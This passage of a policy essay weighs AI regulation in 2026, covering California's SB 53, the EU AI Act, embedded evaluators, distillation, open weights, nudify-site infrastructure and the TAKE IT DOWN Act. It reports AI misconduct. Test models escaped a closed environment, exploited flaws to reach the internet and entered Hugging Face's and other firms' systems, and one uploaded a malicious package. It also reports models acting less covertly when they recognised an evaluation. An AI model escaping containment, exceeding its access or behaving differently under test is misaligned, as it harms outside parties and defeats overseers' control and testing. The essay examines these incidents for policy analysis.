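Controlling access while leaving research alone assumes that little serious harm arises before the points where access is controlled. The incidents of 2026 are the best test of that assumption so far. In OpenAI's case, models under test broke out of a closed environment, used security weaknesses to reach the internet and got into Hugging Face's systems. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months earlier, while executives pressed for faster testing.

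Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models got into outside systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

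A rule about customers or releases would not have prevented these break-ins. They did far less damage than the catastrophes SB 53 describes, so the premise that little serious harm arises before release has held so far. It probably won't hold much longer without better controls, because the same mistake with a more capable model could do much more damage. The most useful points of control in these cases were inside the companies, which could have cut the test machines off from the internet.

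SB 53 covers internal use, but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the OpenAI break-in didn't meet the threshold for a compulsory report. Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The only other kind is a model deceiving its own developer to escape control, which counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows an increased risk of catastrophe. A developer therefore doesn't always have to tell the state when its model breaks into another company's computers.

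OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The next month Newsom ordered state agencies to propose wider incident reporting, outside evaluators and a way to shut models down in an emergency (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). OpenAI also faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs accuse it of violating California's computer-crime law and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. If they win, ordinary liability could do more than a $1 million fine to make companies secure their tests.

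### Which duties start before release

The rules differ in how far they reach inside a company.

| Rule | Before release | At or after release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework covering internal use, regular summaries of internal risks, incident reports | Report on each new model |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission at 10²⁵ calculations, risk management during development of models meant for the market | Documentation, continued testing, incident reports |
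| Federal order | Optional check on whether a model qualifies, then optional access for up to 30 days | Nothing |
| September accord | Voluntary controls, auditor and board committee | The same |
| California's November proposals | Independent testing during training, emergency shutdown, possible cap on self-improving AI | Independent testing continues |

The EU AI Act imposes strict duties on a company that plans to sell a model, but it leaves a gap for models that the company keeps for its own use. The Act's explanatory recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that only helps a company's own researchers could fit that description. Its developer might have to do little more than notify the Commission about the training run.

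SB 53 applies to such a model, but it mainly requires paperwork. A company must tell the state how it manages the risks of internal use, but it doesn't need official approval for that use, and no official can order it to stop. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced proposals to change that. The state would set minimum standards, independent testers would check models throughout training, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to act quickly on the proposals, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

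### When AI speeds up AI research

Companies now use their models to build better ones, which is the harder problem for laws that apply only once a model is released. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably came from AI's help with the research.

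Faster research may produce better medicines or safer models sooner, and it isn't a harm in itself, but it widens the gap between what a company has and what outsiders have seen. Suppose a company uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it. If progress doubles in speed, the public model is behind the internal one by as much as eight months of progress at the old rate. Quarterly reports also become less useful, because each one has to cover twice as much change.

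METR's estimate is limited because it covers one company, and well-specified tasks are easier for AI than deciding what to research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help its competitors. Such evidence may be better suited to a confidential report to a regulator than to full publication.

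California's proposals include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The state's experts wanted California to have this power but not use it yet. *Newsom*, a page from AI Special Session's campaign for an immediate cap, quotes their conclusion: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately."

This proposal goes beyond governing access, because a cap on AI doing AI research would be a general restriction on development. Someone who wants to leave research alone could instead require companies to report how much of their research AI does and limit which networks and tools those models can reach. That would prevent another Hugging Face break-in. It wouldn't help if the danger is the speed of AI-run research, because regulators can't regain lost preparation time by controlling access later. Ziosi also thinks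 California's law will need to respond to full automation of AI research, which could cause an "intelligence explosion".

### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. Unlike an approved drug, a bank can become dangerous overnight because of one bad decision, so regulators watch the whole company. At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site for years at a time.

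In October 2026 Anthropic announced a private version of this arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
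|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law | Anthropic's consent | OpenAI's consent |
| What they can see | The bank's records in general | About as much as employees | Whatever falls within an agreed scope |
| Who can redact | The bank can't censor the examiners' findings | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Publication | Mostly secret | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
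| Power to order changes | Yes, through their agency | None | None |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have weaker rights to publish. The public will probably learn more from METR than it does from bank examiners, whose reports are usually confidential. METR has already shown some independence by saying publicly that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

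An AI company that dislikes an evaluator's findings may be able to end the evaluation if the evaluator is there only by consent, whereas a bank can't end an examination for that reason. Legal power still doesn't guarantee good supervision. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. Evaluators who can't give orders depend on others to act on what they publish.

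California is slowly building a legal basis for outside checks. Two laws Governor Newsom signed in September set criteria for independent verification organisations and require a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the verification organisations as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a system exceeds the legal minimum. Until the registry opens, companies will mostly choose who inspects them.

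Inspectors who are independent of the industry will also be hard to find, because few people have the skills. *Trust but Verify* discloses that one of its contributors has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and Ball, who advised on the paper, now works for OpenAI. Such moves carry expertise into government as well as out of it, but an evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to judge it leniently.

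### Developers outside the rules

A developer can make a capable model without reaching any of these thresholds. V3, a Chinese model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, rivalled leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek's published figures imply that training it took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. American states would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or customers in the country.

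Supporters of this regulation usually reply that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, so supervising a few leading companies warns everyone else. The EU can also apply its rules to any foreign company that offers a model there. Both points are fair, but a warning only helps if someone uses it to repair software or improve the screening of DNA orders. If smaller developers can match today's frontier in a year or two, supervising the leaders gives everyone else about that long to prepare.

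### Tests that companies or models can game

A company may prepare a model for a test without making it safer. The version of Llama 4 that Meta submitted to a popular chatbot ranking in April 2025 was different from the one it released to the public. Models can also behave differently during tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised that they were being evaluated.

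Regulators can respond by making tests more realistic and by looking at how models behave in everyday work. Car regulators learned a similar lesson from Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected laboratory tests and reduced their emissions during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Realistic tests of AI also need strong barriers, because Anthropic's models were most destructive when they treated the real internet as a simulation. Embedded evaluators have an advantage because they can read records of how a model behaved over months of internal use, which are harder to fake than a single test.

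### Costs that favour large companies

Rules with fixed costs are easier for big companies to bear. Compliance that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed California's auditing laws for a related reason, arguing that they would add a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the same laws, which a sceptic could read as a large company welcoming costs that its smaller rivals will find harder to pay.

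High thresholds address most of this objection. A start-up that builds an application on someone else's model has no duties under SB 53's frontier rules, and a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations can also pay for a few compliance staff. Compliance costs matter more for a company just above a threshold, which is a reason to increase duties gradually with size.

Voluntary arrangements can favour large companies even more. Smaller laboratories were unhappy that the White House kept its review framework private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. A small company can at least read SB 53 and object to it in public. Under the June order, participating developers also help the government choose which "trusted partners" get the most capable models early. The order gives a company that is not chosen no right of appeal.

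## Controlling how models reach users

Even when a developer is supervised, who can use its models depends mostly on whether it keeps the weights on its own servers or publishes them.

### Hosted models and open weights

Customers of a hosted model send requests over the internet and get answers, but never receive the weights. The owner can therefore check who the customers are, record or refuse their requests, close their accounts, or withdraw the model.

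In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using them. The order came three days after the models' release. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the government hadn't asked for a general shutdown, but Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. A company that doesn't know its customers' nationalities can't obey such an order more narrowly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need to check users' nationalities. The suspension was temporary, and Anthropic now sells a later version of Fable to the public.

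An owner who has this control may not use it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. At its peak Grok produced up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025). xAI could have made Grok refuse from the start, but it didn't limit the feature to paying users until January 9 or add safeguards against undressing until January 14. For *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches online abuse, searched X for requests to change a woman's clothes or appearance. It found more than 428,000 posts between November and April, most of them from the two weeks before the new safeguards. There were still 15,000 in March, but by then Grok seemed to be refusing.

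Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't fix a mistake in the model's safeguards. OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 as a hosted model and filtered both the requests and the pictures. The filters were imperfect, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Four months later Stability AI published the weights of a rival model, Stable Diffusion. It also had a filter, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off by editing the code, and nobody could enforce the licence. Users soon built tools that could put a person into any scene they described, using only three to five photographs of that person.

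### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give customers access to a hosted model gradually. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to sell the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes this decision to the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. The model had found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

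The software developer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction the same day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (2026). Two months later, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The jump in exploitation is a good reason to restrict the model, because a working exploit mainly helps attackers, whereas finding flaws helps defenders at least as much. The evidence is weaker support for the view that the partners needed this particular model to find their flaws.

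By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws, and Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says checking, reporting and fixing the flaws had become the slowest step. This limits what a delay can achieve, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that a partner has found but not fixed.

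In the same announcement, Anthropic said it had not yet developed safeguards robust enough for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic had described the challenge as making safeguards both strong and precise, and Fable 5's safeguards gave up some precision. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, which is available to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

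Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's hacking tests, which suggests that the safeguards worked there, but a hospital's security staff also got the weaker model unless Anthropic had approved them for the stronger one. Users complained. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic's next model, Opus 5, passes fewer requests to a weaker model, and the company deliberately kept hacking tasks out of its training. In October, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals who apply and qualify.

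If Anthropic checks who its users are, it can be less strict about what they ask, because the same request can come from people with different purposes. A question about picking locks, for example, could come from a burglar or a locksmith. But Anthropic then has to decide which users are legitimate.

### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can copy some of the abilities of a strong hosted model through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions, saving the answers and training another model to give similar ones. The developer never gets the original's weights and still needs its own base model and chips, but it can skip much of the expensive work of discovering what good answers look like. The filters that the original's owner runs on its servers don't apply to the copy.

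In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so such a campaign is hard to spot by looking at one customer at a time. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind the accusation, though no other company could have them.

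Hosting helps Anthropic defend its models against copying. Fable 5 also hands requests that look like distillation to Opus 4.8, so a copier who triggers the safeguard learns from the weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company now keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help it manage malicious activity. This should make patterns across many accounts easier to see, but it also takes some privacy from honest businesses.

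The US government has also started to act against distillation, and the Business Times article on Moonshot describes the crackdown, along with the new chip rule, as a threat to Chinese developers. Existing export controls are poorly suited to distillation because they were written for shipped goods, and a distiller receives only text. An order like the one in June, which barred foreigners from a model, would stop distillers who gave their real names. But the accounts in Anthropic's accusation were fraudulent, so such an order would have stopped them only with much stricter identity checks.

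### What a rule can reach after an open release

Publishing a model's weights removes the developer's control over it, but most people who misuse an open model still depend on other companies. They usually download a version that somebody has already adapted, or pay a website to run one for them.

People usually adapt an image model with a LoRA adapter, a small add-on file that teaches it a person's face from a handful of photographs. Civitai, an American site, is the largest marketplace for adapters that make sexual images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 items on the site and found that 33,804 (15%) imitated real people. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) examined 4,847 of these offers and found that a small group of users accounted for most of the deepfake activity,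 which mainly targeted female celebrities.

Civitai changed its rules in 2025 because of payment companies. It first banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped users from earning money with the likenesses of real people, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. This didn't satisfy its card processor, and the site had to stop taking card payments on May 23, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. The same month, Civitai banned all models designed to imitate real people, citing both payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

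Users saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, whose rules also forbid sexual content made without consent. Kamachee and colleagues cite an investigation that found Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. But researchers had counted about seven times as many on Civitai, so the ban probably made such models harder for casual users to find. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) suggests a stricter rule, under which a site would host a model of a real person only with evidence of that person's consent.

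Card companies are clumsy regulators. Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) says that the network allows all lawful purchases and requires merchants to prevent unlawful ones, but payment processors often refuse lawful adult businesses too. 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn* quotes a trade association whose survey found that Stripe, a payment company, had banned nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses. Meanwhile, Stripe was processing sales for AI sites that exploited these workers' images.

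### The companies behind nudify services

Nudify services often charge a dollar or less for a picture. ISD found 181 websites offering these or similar services, which together averaged 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total adds up the visitors to each site, so it probably counts some people more than once. Of the 163 sites that worked in Britain, only two properly checked that users were adults.

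| What the sites need | Main providers, and number of the 181 sites | What a site could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Fast delivery and protection from attacks | Cloudflare, 104 | Another delivery network |
| Hosting for the pages users see | Vercel, 28 | Another host |
| A domain name | Namecheap, 65 | Another registrar |
| Card payments | Square named on 39, Stripe on 27, PayPal on 20 | Cryptocurrency, Telegram's currency |

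In *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, Lakatos found a similar pattern among 85 sites. Amazon or Cloudflare served 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. ISD says nothing suggests that the infrastructure companies know what they are supporting.

Cloudflare is a weaker chokepoint than its share suggests, because the sites use modern web software that, ISD found, lets their operators move quickly to another provider. Spammers could similarly replace their domain registrars more easily than their banks.

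Payments are harder to judge. ISD didn't check whether the payment companies named on the sites really served them. Its researchers followed the payments on 28 sites and found that "pay by card" buttons often led to a cryptocurrency company, so the card network might see only a purchase of cryptocurrency. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) had already found that the network behind a service called Clothoff sent customers' payments through separate websites. One popular site in ISD's study recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts, promising them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

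At least four of the 28 sites took Telegram Stars, a currency for the messaging app Telegram that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores. Apple and Google forbid nudify apps, but users can pay for the same service inside Telegram with currency bought through their stores. Apple and Google are in a better position than the card networks to stop this, because they can set conditions for Telegram as a whole.

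There are also fewer operators than websites. ISD found at least 12 groups of sites with signs of a common owner. One of the busiest services had registered in both England and Belize, and its terms specified Estonian law. Closing one site often leaves its owner with several others, so it makes more sense to pursue the owner.

### What happened when companies withdrew their services

App stores were slow to act against nudify apps. In March 2026 ISD could still find the apps in both Apple's and Google's stores with ordinary search terms, but by June the same searches no longer returned them. Nobody has measured how many users gave up and how many went to a website instead.

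Restricting social media alone wouldn't reduce traffic to nudify websites much. Less than 4% of visits to the ten busiest sites came from social media, while 52% came from people who went there directly and 25% from unpaid search results. Search engines could therefore do more than social media platforms to reduce traffic. 404 Media describes a study in which a nudify tool was Bing's first result for each of three obvious search terms.

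Traffic to nonconsensual nude generators showed little effect from the scattered measures of 2025. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* tracked ten leading sites and found more than 10 million total visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff had 1.98 million, over twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. Meta had publicly promised to act against such services but ran at least 9,156 advertisements for them in the months after September 10. Nobody has tried a coordinated withdrawal, so these figures are a poor test of whether one would work.

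The best-studied withdrawal involves MrDeepFakes, a large site where people shared fake pornographic videos and paid others to make them. CBS News reported in *AI-generated porn site Mr. Deepfakes shuts down* that the site closed in May 2025 because a company it depended on had stopped serving it. A week earlier, the House of Representatives had passed a federal law against publishing such images. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined whether activity then rose on three other forums. It used each forum's sections for other kinds of pornography to estimate how the deepfake section would have developed without the closure and the law.

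Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the closure and the law mainly moved the activity elsewhere. The deepfake section of one forum received 737 more posts a week than they expected, and a 4chan board where most threads asked for fake images received 3,294 more. On the third forum, posts labelled as AI-generated rose by 103 a week, while two related categories showed no significant change.

Some of the increase must have other causes. MrDeepFakes had fewer than 49,000 posts in its seven years, or about 130 a week, so its former users would have had to become far more active to account for 737 extra posts on one forum. The rise on that forum also began in March, before either event, and 4chan had been offline for most of the two weeks before the vote. Better and cheaper tools probably explain much of the growth. Still, the study gives no sign that losing one major site reduced the total.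 In that respect the result resembles that of Britain's block of The Pirate Bay, which left users with plenty of other sites.

### The dispute over open weights

Supporters of open weights can point to two events of 2026. When the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners, every customer lost access to two models at once, including businesses that had done nothing wrong. A company running its own copy of an open model could have kept using it. Hugging Face also used an open Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI models that had escaped. Researchers who study how to remove dangerous abilities from a model also need weights that they can alter. Curl and Rozenshtein note that when hundreds of applications use an open model, it may be unfair to blame the model's makers for what one application does.

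The case against publishing a model is that it can't be undone and that users can remove the safeguards. Kamachee and colleagues argue that developers who publish a realistic video model without filtering its training data or adding lasting safeguards contribute foreseeably to the abuse that follows. They examined ten popular open video models and found that none of the developers had reported testing what their model would do after users retrained it on harmful material. That is the most important test for an open model, because retrained versions cause much of the harm.

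Kamachee and colleagues dispute the common objection that one developer's restraint changes nothing because comparable models are already available. They argue that obstacles reduce harm even when some people get past them, and that safeguards on the next model still matter because users adopt new models.

Stability AI filtered most sexual images out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. On Civitai, users had made 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 but only 186 of version 2, a fall of 99.5%. Kamachee and colleagues see this as a success for filtering, but their figures imply that non-sexual variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930. This suggests that users had mostly abandoned version 2, while version 1 was still available. After complaints, Stability AI appears to have put sexual content back into the training data of its next major model, which then attracted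 19,015 sexual variants.

Filtering therefore made that model less useful for abuse, but there is little evidence that it reduced abuse overall. Filtering would work better if every leading developer did it, because users would have to choose between an old model without the filter and a new, filtered one that makes better pictures. Filtering sexual images also harms honest users fairly little. Removing hacking skill from a general-purpose model harms them more, because programmers need much of the same knowledge to write secure software.

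How long a hosted model's safeguards protect people depends on how soon an open model can do the same things. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for Chinese models since 2023 is a reasonable guide, though the gap in hacking ability may differ from the gap on general tests. A seven-month lag from April 2026, when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, would end in November. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of that class within six to twelve months, and warned that these companies might release them without safeguards.

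## Prohibiting harmful uses and guarding the last steps to harm

Once people can download a capable model, the law can act only on what they do with it. Some writers think the law should focus on use anyway. The article *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* takes this position in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum.

### The argument for regulating use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the most careful version of this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails people a link to a harmful web page. The email itself looks like any other message about a deadline, and the model that writes it has no access to the linked page. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want defences where attacks arrive, such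 as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images. They first made the same exception for intimate images of adults who hadn't consented, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the adult consented. A developer can still block all nudes, which restricts honest users much less than blocking all emails would.

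O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful. That seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede much of it in the exceptions in their original essay. Two of the essay's other examples are also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor thought open models added little risk in hacking. That is hard to maintain now that Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious flaws and open models have followed some months behind. They also thought that would-be bioterrorists mainly lacked laboratory skills, which models of that time did little to supply. But in 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problem-solving.

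Other supporters of use rules argue from AI's unreliability. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, draw on several years of building DBOT, a group of AI agents that values companies in the style of a well-known finance professor. They think guaranteeing how such systems will behave is practically impossible, so they want laws and company monitoring to address how people use them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that the tools needed to test a model in advance don't exist yet, and favors continuous checks in real use. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, argues that frontier developers can't manage the risks in every industry on their own.

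a16z, an investment firm with stakes in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer, but has no special rules for making hammers. The comparison works for fraud, where a person chooses the victim and the method, but less well for a tool that can choose its own method.

### Where rules on use are weakest

A penalty deters people who expect to face it. If a fraud earns $1,000, the fine is $10,000 and the police catch one offender in a hundred, the expected fine is only $100. Offenders who are anonymous or abroad are harder to catch, and a larger fine won't deter them if they have no money that a court can seize.

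Punishment also comes too late for irreversible harm, such as a pandemic, and the threat of prison does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness before the Canadian parliament called policing each use of a general-purpose model a "losing game of whac-a-mole" for the most extreme risks.

The third weakness concerns harm that no user intended. Dhar and Sedoc open their case for use rules with Anthropic's agents exploiting flaws in government websites. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) draw the opposite conclusion from such incidents, because the incidents happened during research and testing, before any outsider had the models. They cite a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong, and they want policymakers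 to oversee the writing of scientific protocols for such experiments.

Criminal laws on hacking usually require intent, and nobody at these companies meant to break into computers. Those laws may therefore not apply, even if supporters of use rules argue that a company testing a model is also using it. Lawmakers could instead punish carelessness, for example by making a company liable for connecting a test machine to the internet by mistake. This rule would be sensible, but it would regulate how laboratories run experiments.

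### A prohibition: intimate deepfakes

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers real and fake intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. President Trump signed it in May 2025, and its criminal provisions took effect immediately. Platforms had until May 19, 2026 to set up a way for people to request removal.

| Conduct | Duty or offence | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a fake of an adult | A crime if it causes or is meant to cause harm | 2 years in prison |
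| Publishing a fake of a child | A crime if meant to abuse, humiliate or arouse | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake | A crime if meant to intimidate, extort or distress | 18 months, or 30 if it shows a child |
| Running a platform for users' content | Remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and try to remove known identical copies | $53,088 per violation |

WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live* (2026) is the source for the civil penalty. The Act's removal duty doesn't apply to email or internet access providers.

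The Act prohibits publishing a fake, so a person who makes one and keeps it hasn't broken this law. Its definition of a fake also covers only images that a reasonable person couldn't distinguish from real ones. That may exclude crude or obviously artificial pictures, which can still humiliate someone.

The first conviction illustrates both points. James Strahler, an Ohio man, harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated sexual images. Beck, a reporter for the newsletter Court Watch, writes that one victim could tell the AI-generated images were fake because they looked glossy and mismatched. Strahler pleaded guilty, so no jury had to decide whether the images met the definition. A refusal by one developer would have made little difference to him, because he had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone, according to the Department of Justice.

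404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that a man named Strahler was sentenced to 15 years. The sentence is a poor guide to the Act's strength because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child abuse. Local police had already arrested him and a court had ordered him to leave one victim alone, but prosecutors say he kept offending. Beck doubts that the Act will do much against people who target a single former partner or classmate, since the first three defendants were all accused of large-scale abuse.

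The Act has reached at least one operation abroad. In June 2026 American officials seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual fakes of famous women. The Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes how Italian police reported the site, American investigators shared evidence under an international treaty on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Without such cooperation, a foreign operator might lose only the domain name, which is cheap to replace.

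### Whether platforms take images down

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints and announced that it had reminded 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, of their obligations. Later in May it warned 12 nudify websites that they had no process for removal requests, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). A nudify site could fix that violation by adding a request form and still go on making images. The FTC was still inviting complaints in September, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), and it does not seem to have taken any platform to court.

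The best evidence that a legal duty changes what platforms do comes from before the deadline. Qiwei Li and colleagues at the University of Michigan posted 50 AI-generated nudes of fictional people on X, then reported 25 as copyright violations and 25 under X's own policy on nudity without consent. *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online?* (Hindi, 2026) reports that X removed all the images in the first group within 25 hours, but none in the second group after three weeks. The study covers one platform and a small sample, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that X will respond to a request backed by law, though it doesn't show how quickly X responds to requests under the new Act.

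Platforms don't have to publish how many removal requests they receive or how often they meet the deadline. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to publish these figures voluntarily. It also warns that victims could struggle to keep up with AI that quickly makes many different images. The Act only requires platforms to search for identical copies, so victims have to find each new fake and file another request.

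The Act probably also leads platforms to remove lawful images, because they risk a penalty for ignoring a valid request but can't be sued for removing a lawful image in good faith. The Act also lacks the DMCA's procedure for restoring a file when the user objects, and many copyright notices were questionable even with that procedure. A high error rate may be worth accepting for intimate images, because wrongly removing a photograph usually does less harm than leaving a fake nude online.

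### The EU's banned practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. Companies may not sell or use AI to manipulate people in ways that seriously harm them, to read emotions at work or school (except for medical or safety reasons), or to build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), an amendment adds nudify apps to the banned uses from December 2026. Unlike the American law, that ban would apply to the tool before anyone publishes a picture.

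Most of the bans depend on purpose and context. For example, the police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime based solely on a personality profile, but they may use it to support a human assessment based on facts about the person's conduct. An inspector has to look at how officers use the software in real cases, because examining the software itself won't show which of these they are doing.

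### Free speech

American courts have been hostile to broader prohibitions on deepfakes, especially in politics. California passed two election laws in 2024. AB 2839 let people sue those who maliciously spread deceptive election content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label it. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with a fake voice of Kamala Harris, challenged both laws. AB 2839 allowed parody only with a label as large as the biggest text on the screen, which Kohls said would leave no room for his video.

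Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. He rejected AB 2655 because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post. In January 2026, in a case brought by the satirical website The Babylon Bee, another federal judge struck down Hawaii's law, which made it a crime in election years to spread deceptive AI-generated media with reckless disregard for the harm to a candidate.

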